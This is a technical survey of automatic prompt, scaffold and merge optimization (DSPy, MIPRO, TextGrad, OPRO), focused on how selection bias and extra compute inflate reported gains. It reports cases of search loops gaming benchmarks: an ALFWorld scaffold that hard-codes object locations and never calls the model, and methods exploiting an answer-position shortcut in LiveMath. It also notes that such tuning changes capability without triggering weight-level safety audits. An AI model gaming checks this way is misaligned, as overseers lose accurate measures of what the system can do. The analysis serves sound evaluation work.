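# Optimizing Prompts, Scaffolds and Model Merges as Learnable Parameters

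## What can be tuned without training a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, and for a long time improving a model mostly meant training it further. A deployed system also has prompts, the written instructions that go in with each request, and a scaffold, the code and text around the model that determine what it sees, which tools it can use and the order of its steps. Many 2026 papers call the scaffold a harness. Engineers used to write prompts and scaffolds by hand. Increasingly, a program tries out variants and keeps the better ones, without changing the weights.

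The scaffold alone can make a large difference. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists ten scaffolds around one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with pass rates from 58.0% to 81.8% on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks. Lee, Nair and colleagues could not reproduce the top score from its published code. Excluding that score, the highest pass rate is 76.4%, which still leaves a gap of 18 points between systems with identical weights.

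Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, write such a system as a pair (M, H), where M is the executor model, the one that performs the tasks, and H is everything that is not weights, prompts included. The tuning problem is then easy to state. Hold M fixed. Draw a task x from the kind of tasks the system should handle, let the system make one complete attempt at it (a rollout, τ), and give the attempt a reward r(τ, x), for instance 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it fails. The aim is to

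choose H to maximize E[ r(τ, x) ],

where E stands for the average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's output. Nobody can compute an average over all future tasks, so a search works with the mean score on a finite sample of them, the search set. Most of the trouble with these methods comes from that substitution.

### Search in place of gradients

Training solves a similar problem for the weights by gradient descent. Every step from weights to output is smooth arithmetic, so calculus can show which direction to nudge each weight to reduce the error. A prompt has no such direction because words are discrete, and there is no half step from "list" to "explain". Scaffold code also branches, for example by taking a different path if a test fails. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) models these branches as functions that return either 0 or 1, and ordinary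 gradients do not pass through such functions. In addition, many models are reachable only through an API, a service that takes in text and returns text, and *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) treats gradient methods as infeasible in that setting.

People who have a model's weights can use gradients to tune its prompts. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers "soft" prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the model in place of words. Gradient descent works on these prompts because the numbers are continuous. AutoPrompt, which *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reviews, uses gradients to guide a search over real tokens. Neither approach helps with a program that calls a closed model and then decides what to do next.

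A loop of proposing, scoring and selecting replaces the gradient. It is called an outer loop because it runs around the whole system. The proposals usually come from a language model called the optimizer model, which can be the same model as the executor. The methods differ mainly in what the optimizer model is given. APE, an early method, has it infer instructions from worked examples, OPRO gives it past instructions with their scores, and EvoPrompt mutates and recombines a population of prompts.

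Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customers' messages into complaints, questions and orders, and an employee has labelled ten messages by hand. The optimizer model offers three instructions:

| Candidate instruction | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Classify this message. | 6 |
| Answer with one word: complaint, question or order. | 7 |
| The same, plus: if a message both complains and asks, call it a complaint. | 8 |

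The loop keeps the last variant, shows the optimizer model the two messages that still went wrong, and prompts it for new variants. None of this requires access to the executor's internals. Larger systems work the same way but tune bigger components. DSPy tunes the prompts of multi-step pipelines, and in Meta-Harness each candidate is a whole Python program.

Merging fits the scheme less neatly, because it does produce new weights. Take two models that different teams fine-tuned from the same base. For every weight w, compute

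w(merged) = a × w(first) + (1 − a) × w(second).

The coefficient a is a single number, and an outer loop can search over it as it did over the three instructions. The loop builds the merged model at a = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, scores each version on the search set, and keeps the best. A realistic merge recipe has more numbers, perhaps a coefficient for each layer plus a choice of which layers to use, but blind search can handle dozens of numbers, though not billions. Mixing the weights is simple arithmetic, so most of the compute goes to scoring. No training run produced the merged model's weights, although training produced the models that were merged.

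### The best of many noisy scores

A search can raise its score on the search set without improving the system, most obviously by overfitting. An overfitted candidate exploits peculiarities of the tasks it was scored on. Ding and colleagues report an extreme case from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent must find and move objects. The search grew the scaffold of a small Qwen model from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% success on the search set. The final program contained a table of each object's usual locations and never called the language model.

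A system can also score higher by luck, without any exploit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the basic calculation. A system with a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a rival's score of 52 does not show that it is better. For the shop's ten messages, at a true accuracy of 70%, the same formula gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the winner's lead of one message is close to meaningless.

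Suppose a loop picks the best of 40 candidates, the number that one Meta-Harness run generated. Assume that all 40 have a true accuracy of 50% and that their scores on 100 tasks are independent. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 5 percentage points, so the winner will score about 61% on average, even though its true accuracy is 50%. This is selection bias, often called the winner's curse.

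Eleven points is too high an estimate for most real loops, because the candidates all answer the same tasks. A sample with many easy tasks raises every candidate's score together, which doesn't affect which one wins and averages out to zero across samples. Only the luck specific to each candidate adds to the bias. When any two candidates' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.75 the 11 points become about 5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly notes that scoring two models on the same questions reduces the noise in their difference without requiring more questions, provided roughly the same questions are hard for both.

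Measured chance baselines are smaller than estimates that treat candidates' scores as independent. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) ran GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites prompts after reading failed attempts, with 100 validation questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining several documents. By chance alone, the best of its nine candidates would gain a median of 2.6 points. Nine independent scores with a standard error of 5 would give about 7, though this comparison is rough because that standard error assumes scores near 50%, which may not hold for HotpotQA. GEPA's measured gain was 1.3 points, below the chance median. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its gain was 6.0 points, above the 95th percentile of what chance would give, and its gain on a held-out test was 4.4 points.

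Even a smaller bias can account for all of a small gain. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. The best prompt beat the starting one by 1.9 points in accuracy on whichever group of comments scored lowest, but chance alone would give a gain of 2.7 points. On the whole test, the gain was 0.7 points, and chance would give 0.8.

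Even with shared tasks, scores are noisy because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang finds that in paired comparisons this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, sharing questions lowers the smallest difference that would count as significant from 11 points to 8, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Extra rollouts cost money, which leaves less for testing other candidates.

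In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) model the more realistic case in which candidates do differ. Let s be the spread of true quality among the candidates and e the noise specific to each one's score. In their model, the real fraction of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is s²/(s² + e²). If the candidates are nearly equal and the search set is small, almost none of the lead is real. In their data for 16 questions, the fraction ranged from 1% to 51%.

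They also watched whole loops run. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with 600 separate questions to show the true accuracy. With 16 questions in the search set, the final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions it was 1 to 5. GEPA's validation scores had the same problem: with 16 questions they put the improvement on TREC, a question-sorting task, at 38.8 points when the real one was 19.2. (GEPA's own paper reports separate test results, so its published gains are not in doubt on this account.)

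The prompts GEPA found with 16 questions were about as good as those it found with 256, because the smaller set left budget for far more search. Here the bias distorted the reported score much more than it harmed the prompts. Small sets did less well in the other tests, and none of the tests covered agents on long tasks. Hu and Tang expect a larger bias where rollouts vary more.

The standard remedy is a held-out set of tasks used only to measure the candidate finally chosen. Even a small set helps. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 held-out questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many published gains. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that once a search has reused its tasks, finding the candidate that scored highest is different from estimating how well the tuning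 procedure would do on fresh tasks. A developer deciding whether to deploy needs the estimate for fresh tasks.

Held-out tasks can fail to reveal a shortcut when they come from the same benchmark as the tasks used in the search. Ding and colleagues found that several search methods exploited the same shortcut in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test in which one answer position was correct unusually often. A scaffold that favours that position can also score well on held-out LiveMath questions without being any better at mathematics.

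### Several attempts, and what an audit looks at

A tuned scaffold can also score higher simply by using more computation on each task, which is called test-time scaling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, distinguish parallel sampling, where the system makes several independent attempts and picks one, from sequential refinement, where each attempt revises the one before. Neither requires a better prompt or scaffold. A search may well find either method, for instance by writing a scaffold that takes a majority vote over five answers, and the gain then looks like the result of better scaffold design.

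Pass@1 is the expected share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a system succeeds in two of five attempts at a task, and we want to estimate pass@2. There are ten ways to choose two of the five attempts, and three of them contain no success, so the estimate is 7/10. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this standard estimator and shows that the simpler calculation from the 40% success rate, 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, is too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when a system has no successes, the estimate and its estimated error are both zero, which does not prove that the true chance of success is zero.

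A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the command-line benchmark, using the same scaffold throughout. Single attempts solved 69.9% of tasks. Using the tasks' own tests to pick the successful attempt raised this to 84.8%, while having the model pick raised it to 74.7%. A scaffold found by search has to beat results like these at equal cost before anyone can claim it is better.

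This matters for safety because many checks cover the model but not the system around it. A weight-level audit is a check that examines a trained model's weights or its behaviour under a standard prompt, or that is triggered by training. Examples include inspecting the network's internals, testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and requiring a new evaluation after each training run. Prompt and scaffold search involves no training and leaves both the weights and the behaviour under a standard prompt unchanged. Merging changes the weights, but it involves no training run that would trigger a new evaluation.

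This kind of tuning raises two questions. The first is how much capability it adds after subtracting the effects of selection bias and extra computation. The second is what an audit of the model misses if the prompts, scaffold or merge recipe can change afterward.

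## DSPy and the compiling of prompt pipelines

The shop's message sorter needed only one prompt, but many systems chain several model calls together. In 2023, developers usually wrote the prompt for each call by trial and error. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) compared this to setting a classifier's weights by hand and warned that a prompt that works for one model or pipeline may fail for another.

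DSPy is an open-source Python library in which the developer declares what each model call takes in and returns, and connects the calls with ordinary code. A compiler then searches for the instructions and worked examples that score best with a particular model. When the model changes, the developer can run the compiler again instead of rewriting the prompts.

### Declaring a program

Consider a program for questions that require two Wikipedia articles. It writes a search query, reads the results, writes a second query in light of them, and then answers:

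```
context = []
repeat twice:
    query = write_query(context, question)
    context = context + search(query)
return write_answer(context, question)
```

The developer first gives each kind of model call a signature, which names its inputs and outputs. Here the signatures are `context, question -> search_query` and `context, question -> answer`. DSPy builds a basic prompt from these names, so they need to be meaningful. The developer can also add an instruction in plain English.

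A module turns a signature into a function the program can call. The simplest one, Predict, has the model produce the output directly. ChainOfThought adds a field for reasoning before the output and works with any signature. This program has two modules, one for queries and one for answers, and makes three model calls per question because the query module runs twice. Each module stores its own instruction and worked examples, which are the parameters the compiler tunes.

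A metric is the function that computes a run's reward. It might check only that the answer matches the known one, or it might also require the answer to appear in a retrieved passage. An optimizer, in DSPy's vocabulary, is a search algorithm that takes the program, some training questions and the metric, and returns a tuned copy of the program. (This is not the same as the optimizer model, which only some of these algorithms use.)

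### Turning successful runs into examples

Worked examples in a prompt often help a model, but the query module starts with none. The training data contain questions and final answers, and nobody has written down good search queries. DSPy gets them by bootstrapping, which means reusing the program's own successful runs. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* gives the procedure:

1. Run the program on a training question and record the input and output of every model call. This record is a trace. A stronger model can stand in for the executor at this stage.
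2. Score the run with the metric, and discard the trace if it fails.
3. Split a passing trace into its separate calls, and store each call as an example for the module that made it.
4. Put the examples into the modules' prompts. By default each module gets up to four of them, and ordinary labelled examples can bring the total to 16.

Before each run, the optimizer removes the current question from any examples already in the prompts so the model can't copy the answer. A random-search variant builds 16 candidate programs, most of them by shuffling the training questions and bootstrapping again, and keeps the one that scores best.

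The metric usually checks only the final answer, so a trace with bad reasoning can pass. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, show a run of a similar two-search program with Mistral 7B, a small open model. The program had to identify the smallest North American deer subject to Foster's rule, which concerns how species change in size on islands. The model described the rule as a formula for estimating a mammal's weight from the surface area of its ears, and searched for deer ear sizes. The search still found an article on the Key deer, the right answer. An exact-match metric would pass this trace, and the invented formula could then go into the prompt as an example of good reasoning.

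Khattab and colleagues tested bootstrapping with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, both long obsolete. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 scored 25.2% on the test set when the program asked for the answer directly. Two rounds of bootstrapping, with the program from the first round as the teacher in the second, raised this to 61.7%. The search had found prompts that let the model reason step by step inside the answer field before giving its result. The metric allowed this because it read only the last number in the field, and this looseness did no harm in this case.

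With ChainOfThought, bootstrapped examples scored 72.9% on the test set, and examples with human-written reasoning scored 72.4%. That is a tie on about 1,300 questions, but the bootstrapped examples didn't require anyone to write out the reasoning. Their lead was larger on the development set, 80.3% to 78.6%, but the search had used that set to choose among them. Combining the answers of several bootstrapped programs raised the test score to 81.6%. This gain comes from test-time scaling, since each question requires several runs.

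The two-search program is designed for the HotpotQA benchmark. On 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5 scored 31.2% with randomly chosen labelled examples and 39.6% with bootstrapped ones. Llama 2, the smaller model, scored 31.3% and 36.4%, so it did better with bootstrapped examples than GPT-3.5 did with random ones.

### Searching instructions and examples together

Bootstrapping improves a prompt's examples but not its instructions. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong et al., 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimizer that tunes both. DSPy's documentation divides the current version, MIPROv2, into three steps. First, it bootstraps several sets of examples for each module. An optimizer model then writes several instructions for each module, using summaries of the training data and the program's code, some bootstrapped examples and a random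 tip such as "be concise". Finally, MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and examples.

There are too many combinations to try them all. With 10 instructions and 10 example sets, each module has 100 possible settings, so two modules have 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations and three have a million. If there are 300 validation questions and each takes three model calls, scoring all 10,000 combinations for two modules would take 9 million calls.

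MIPROv2 uses fewer model calls by scoring most candidates on a random batch of 35 questions. Every five trials, it takes the candidate with the best average so far and scores it on the full validation set. A search of 50 trials would need 1,750 runs on small batches (50 × 35) and 3,000 on the full set (10 × 300), or about 14,000 model calls in total. It would test at most 0.5% of the combinations.

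MIPRO chooses which combinations to try using a Bayesian surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts how well a combination will score based on the trials so far. Its surrogate is a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which separates the highest-scoring trials from the rest and favours choices that are more common in the high-scoring group. Suppose that after 20 trials, a query instruction appears in three of the best five and one of the other 15. Its frequency is 60% in the first group and about 7% in the second, a ratio of nine, so the search will use it more often. Smoothing allows the search to pick untried options too. The estimator can also model pairs of choices, such as a query instruction that works well only with a particular answer instruction.

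Scores on 35 questions are very noisy, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points at a true accuracy of 45%. Because each trial draws a fresh batch instead of reusing the same questions, a candidate can also score higher just because its batch was easier. The full evaluations reduce this problem, but only a few candidates get one.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks, with GPT-3.5 writing the instructions and Llama 3 8B running the programs. The table gives test scores averaged over five runs. "Instructions only" is MIPRO without examples, and "examples only" is bootstrapping with random search.

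| Task | Untuned | Instructions only | Examples only | MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic puzzles with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotpotQA with extra format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
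| Heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Examples alone beat instructions alone on six of the seven tasks. The exception was the version of HotpotQA in which the required format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date, a place or something else. An instruction can state all of those rules, while a handful of examples can't cover them. The optimizer still had to start from a handwritten prompt containing the rules, because it was poor at inferring them from data.

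The misspelling in the second Iris task, "versicolour" for "versicolor", was originally an accident. Tuning only the examples scored 35 points lower with the misspelling than without it, and tuning the instructions as well recovered 10 of those points. On the heart disease task, which asks a yes-or-no question, the untuned program scored 26.8%, worse than guessing, so some of the 52-point gain from examples may come from fixing how the model answered rather than from better diagnosis.

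MIPRO had the highest average score on five tasks, but its lead over the next-best method on HotpotQA was 0.2 points and not statistically significant. Adding instructions to the search made results worse on plain Iris and heart disease.

### One score for several steps

When the two-search program gives a wrong answer, the score doesn't show whether the query was bad or the model misread a good passage. This is the credit-assignment problem, in which the optimizer has to change several modules based on one final score. Improving one module may also leave the score unchanged, as when better queries retrieve passages that the answer module can't use.

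Changing one module at a time makes it clear which change moved the score, but it is slow, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found it no more effective in preliminary tests. They also adapted OPRO to pipelines. In their main version, the optimizer model gets a separate history for each module, which lists the module's past instructions with the whole program's score beside each, as though that module alone had produced the score. MIPRO uses the optimizer model only to write instructions and uses the surrogate to estimate how much each choice contributes.

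The results give little evidence that the surrogate solves the problem of dividing credit between steps. With instructions only, the adapted OPRO scored 39.0% on HotpotQA to MIPRO's 36.8%, and 32.5% on HoVer to MIPRO's 33.1%. With examples only, a surrogate beat random search by a significant 2 points on ScoNe, but that program has a single module, so there is no credit to divide. On HotpotQA and HoVer, whose programs have two and four modules, the surrogate's lead was 0.4 points and not significant.

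Other methods give the optimizer model written feedback rather than only a score. TextGrad passes criticism back through the pipeline's steps, and GEPA, a later DSPy optimizer, can use feedback on individual modules.

### Tuning prompts and weights together

Passing traces can also serve as training data. Khattab and colleagues used traces from Llama 2 programs to fine-tune T5-Large, a model about one-seventeenth the size. The fine-tuned model scored 39.3% on the HotpotQA development set, against 42.0% for a single bootstrapped Llama 2 program.

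Soylu and colleagues had each model learn from its own traces instead. Their method, BetterTogether, tunes the prompts, trains the weights on successful traces from the tuned program, and then tunes the prompts again. Better prompts should produce more successful traces to train on, and the last step can adapt the prompts to the new weights. They tested full and partial versions of this sequence with three small models on HotpotQA, GSM8K and Iris.

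With Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, the untuned program scored 17.2%. Training only the weights raised the score to 22.9%, tuning only the prompts raised it to 33.8%, and the full sequence raised it to 37.6%. Some combination of prompt and weight tuning scored highest in seven of the nine pairings of model and task. In five of those seven, however, its lead over the best method that tuned only prompts or only weights was 1.5 points or less. For Llama 2 on Iris, the combination scored 65.3% and the best single method 64.0%, a difference of two answers out of 150.

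Prompt tuning alone beat weight training alone in all eight pairings of model and task where both were possible. The weight training was weak, though, because the model could only imitate the untuned program's successes. Llama 2 had too few successes on Iris to train on. Soylu and colleagues write that they do not yet understand why both kinds of tuning matter.

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures. They adapted GRPO, a method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and trains the model toward those that score above the group's average. Their version runs the program 12 times on each training question and gives every model call the final score of its run. It then groups matching calls, such as all the second calls to the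 query module, and computes

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose three of the 12 runs succeed, and each success scores 1 and each failure 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each call in a successful run has an advantage of about +1.7 and each call in a failed run about −0.6. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. This method assigns credit crudely, because a good query also gets a negative advantage when the run fails for some other reason. Over many runs, these errors should largely average out, provided good queries appear more often in successful runs.

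Ziems and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on three tasks: sorting bank customers' messages, answering requests without leaking private details to an outside model, and HoVer. The average score was 66.3 without tuning, 70.0 with MIPROv2, 71.2 with reinforcement learning, and 73.4 with MIPROv2 followed by reinforcement learning. The combination scored best in four of the six pairings of model and task and tied for best in another. In the sixth, Qwen3 on the privacy task, it scored 81.1, below the 83.3 from reinforcement learning alone.

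Prompt tuning seems to help most when the model starts out too weak to learn much from its own runs. With Llama on HoVer, reinforcement learning alone raised the score only from 59.5 to 60.2. After prompt tuning had raised it to 63.4, the same training brought it to 68.3. In one example, the untuned program searched for a full sentence about an actor and found none of the three relevant articles. With MIPROv2's prompt, it used a short keyword query and found two. The program trained with reinforcement learning included more names in its query and found all three.

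Reinforcement learning took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 processors, while MIPROv2 took 1.4 hours on one. MIPROv2 therefore got about three quarters of the gain with 4% of the processor time. It ran only 12 trials, although the two-module HoVer program had 5,184 possible combinations, with 6 instructions and 12 example sets per module. The combined method, unlike prompt tuning alone, would trigger a weight-level audit.

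### Current recommendations

In *Optimizers*, DSPy's selection guide, the maintainers suggest starting with basic bootstrapping. If both the instructions and the examples look weak, they recommend MIPROv2 or GEPA. They treat fine-tuning as the last resort because its extra gain over prompt tuning is "usually small and sometimes negative". For developers who have already tried optimizing prompts and weights separately, they suggest BetterTogether.

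They now warn that tuned examples tend to overfit, while tuned instructions tend to carry over better to new inputs. The emphasis was different in 2024, when examples gave most of the gain. The 2024 data don't show this overfitting. On HoVer, scores were 4.8 points lower on test questions than on training questions with tuned examples, 4.6 points lower with tuned instructions, and 4.9 points lower with no tuning. But those test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, and the warning is mainly about inputs that don't resemble the training examples.

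According to DSPy's guidance, 30 examples can already be useful, but developers should aim for at least 300 and keep a separate test set. For prompt optimizers, it suggests using 20% of the training data to build candidates and 80% to validate them, often the reverse of the split for training a neural network. This is sensible because a few good traces can fill a prompt, but scores are so noisy that it takes many questions to tell similar candidates apart. However, if the developer supplies no validation set, random search by default scores its candidates on the training questions, some of which may already be in the prompt with their answers.

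An inconsistent metric causes trouble earlier, when the optimizer selects traces. If a language model is the judge, for instance, a bad trace may pass by luck and become an example. The maintainers recommend deterministic metrics where possible, and otherwise random search with a held-out validation set to average out the noise.

A run of MIPROv2 or GEPA can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls. It produces a file of instructions and examples that the developer can reuse, so the cost is worth paying mainly for programs that run many times.

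## TextGrad and written feedback in place of gradients

MIPRO's surrogate learns only from scores, which don't show why a prompt failed. A language model that reads the failed attempts can often suggest a reason, and several optimizers use such criticism to decide how to change the prompt. TextGrad, the best known of them, adapts the procedure used to train neural networks, replacing the gradient with written criticism.

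### Two precursors

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter et al., 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method for tuning classification prompts. Each round runs a prompt on 64 training examples and sorts the mistakes into groups of four. For each group, a language model gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused the mistakes, which the paper calls gradients. The model then rewrites the prompt to fix each stated problem and paraphrases the rewrites to produce more candidates. The search scores a sample of the candidates, testing the promising ones on more questions, and keeps the best four for the next round.

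Rewriting a prompt in response to criticism can make it worse. One starting prompt asked whether a political statement was a lie (Yes) or not (No). The model answered No for a senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers, which the dataset labels a lie. The criticism was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases. The new prompt mentioned biases but also asked whether the statement was "true (Yes) or false (No)", which reverses the meaning of the two answers. In another example, the model missed a jailbreak (an attempt to make an AI break its own rules) that mentioned child grooming, and the rewritten prompt asked about child grooming instead of jailbreaks. ProTeGi relies on scoring to filter out such rewrites.

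On four tasks with GPT-3.5, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by an average of 15.3%. Given the same number of candidates, it beat a search that only paraphrased prompts by 3.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many prompts and keeping the best, and less came from the written criticism. Test scores peaked after about three rounds.

OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, uses scores instead of written criticism. The optimizer model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three sample problems, and writes eight new instructions. The model can then follow a trend in the scores. On a line-fitting problem, for example, when the error fell as one coefficient went from 7 to 6 to 5, GPT-4 tended to try 4 next.

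Google's PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% on GSM8K with the well-known instruction "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with the best instruction OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Yang and colleagues chose which instruction to report by its test score, which biases the figure upward, but probably by no more than a point or two because the test has 1,319 questions. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reviews later work, which found that OPRO depends heavily on the optimizer model and that smaller models have trouble using long histories.

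### How TextGrad works

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the use of written criticism from single prompts to whole systems. The library imitates PyTorch, a standard tool for training neural networks. It records the system as a computation graph that shows which pieces of text were used to produce others. A developer can mark any piece of text as a variable to improve.

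Suppose the shop's sorter has the prompt "Classify this message as a complaint, question or order." A customer writes, "Where is my parcel? It was due two weeks ago." The employee labelled this a complaint. One round of TextGrad might go as follows:

1. **Forward pass.** The executor receives the prompt and the message, and answers "question".
2. **Written loss.** An evaluator model compares the answer with the label and writes that the answer is wrong, because the customer is reporting a late delivery.
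3. **Criticism of the answer.** A model reads the answer and the evaluation, and writes that the answer should give more weight to the missed date than to the question mark.
4. **Criticism of the prompt.** A model reads the prompt, the answer and the criticism of the answer. It writes that the prompt gives no rule for messages that report a problem in the form of a question.
5. **Rewrite.** A model reads the prompt and its criticism, and adds: "If a message reports a problem, call it a complaint, even if it is worded as a question."

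In a longer pipeline, TextGrad repeats step 4 at each earlier link until every variable has its own criticism. This takes at most one extra model call per link. The loss can also come from something other than a language model, such as a program's test results or a chemistry simulation.

Each step has a counterpart in backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in a neural network:

| Step | Backpropagation | TextGrad |
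|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Compute an output from the weights | Generate an answer from the prompt |
| Loss | A number | A written evaluation |
| Backward pass | Multiply derivatives link by link | Write a criticism of each input from the criticism of its output |
| Several examples | Add their gradients | Join their criticisms into one text |
| Update | Subtract a small multiple of the gradient | Rewrite the prompt in light of the criticism |

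Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients "a metaphor for textual feedback", and several mathematical properties of real gradients don't carry over. The most important is guaranteed local descent. If g is the gradient of a smooth loss L at weights w, then for a small step size α,

L(w − αg) ≈ L(w) − α‖g‖².

The last term is positive unless the gradient is zero, so a small enough step must reduce the loss on those examples. Rewriting a prompt doesn't guarantee an improvement, as the reversed Yes and No showed. In their prompt-tuning experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore keep a rewrite only if it raises the score on a validation set. TextGrad is thus another loop of proposing, scoring and selecting, but with better-informed proposals.

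A gradient also has a magnitude. It shows how steeply the loss changes, and it shrinks to zero at a minimum. Written criticism has no comparable measure, and a model told to find four flaws in a good prompt will probably still list four. Criticism also has no step size. ProTeGi, for example, leaves the size of each edit to the model.

Written feedback also doesn't add up the way gradients do. The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients, so conflicting changes from different examples offset each other in the right proportion. If one criticism is that answers are too long and another is that they explain too little, the model that rewrites the prompt has to decide how to balance them. The effects of small weight changes also roughly add up, but the effects of wording changes may not. In Yang and colleagues' tests, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the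 problem together" scored 60.5%, but a combination of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored only 49.4%.

Finally, written feedback lacks the exactness of the chain rule, because each criticism is one model's interpretation of another's. In *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that as a coding pipeline grew from 4 modules to 20, TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to more than 32,000. When they had a model summarize the feedback to keep it short, specific corrections turned into general advice such as "improve code quality", and the share of modules that improved after an update fell from 36% to 5%.

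### TextGrad's results in 2024

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tuned prompts for GPT-3.5 and used the stronger GPT-4o to write the feedback. Each run made 12 updates, using three training questions for each. The DSPy baseline used bootstrapped examples and random search, with up to eight examples in the prompt.

| Task | Untuned (%) | DSPy (%) | TextGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 77.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
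| Word sorting | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

On GSM8K, TextGrad matched DSPy without worked examples, which lengthen every request. Adding DSPy's examples to TextGrad's instructions raised the score to 82.1%. The seven-point lead on object counting is uncertain because that test had only 100 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points.

The tuned prompts contain mostly general advice. For object counting, the instructions are to list each item with its quantity, add the quantities and check the total. For GSM8K, they are to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and verify each one.

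Other experiments used the same procedure to revise individual answers instead of the prompt. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51% to 55%, or about eight more correct answers out of 198. TextGrad revised each answer three times and took a majority vote over the versions, so this is test-time scaling. On LeetCode Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, single attempts solved 23%. Reflexion, an earlier method that also revises its code in response to feedback, solved 31%, and TextGrad solved 36%. TextGrad also designed molecules for 58 protein targets, improving their simulated binding and a standard measure of how drug-like they are.

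The evaluator's mistakes limit all of these uses. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a majority-vote check of the reasoning in TextGrad's written loss. This raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% but required about six extra model calls.

### Do the criticisms behave like gradients?

*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) found that optimizer models struggle to understand another model's mistakes and to write a suitable prompt in a single revision. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested whether criticism behaves like a gradient. They had started a different project on the assumption that it did, and questioned this only after trying many versions of the experiments.

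The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA and two sets of puzzles. In Web of Lies, the model must work out which of several people are telling the truth, and in Multistep Arithmetic, it must apply invented mathematical operations. Each run made ten updates and used each of 30 training questions once. In "naive" runs, every new prompt replaced the old one, as in ordinary gradient descent. In "validated" runs, the loop wrote three candidates per update and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions. The naive results are much more informative because there were 30 naive runs per setting and only five validated ones.

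One version replaced TextGrad's sequence of criticisms with a single step, in which the model read the evaluation and wrote a new prompt. The only significant difference was in naive runs on Web of Lies, where the full chain did better. The single step may have been better on Multistep Arithmetic.

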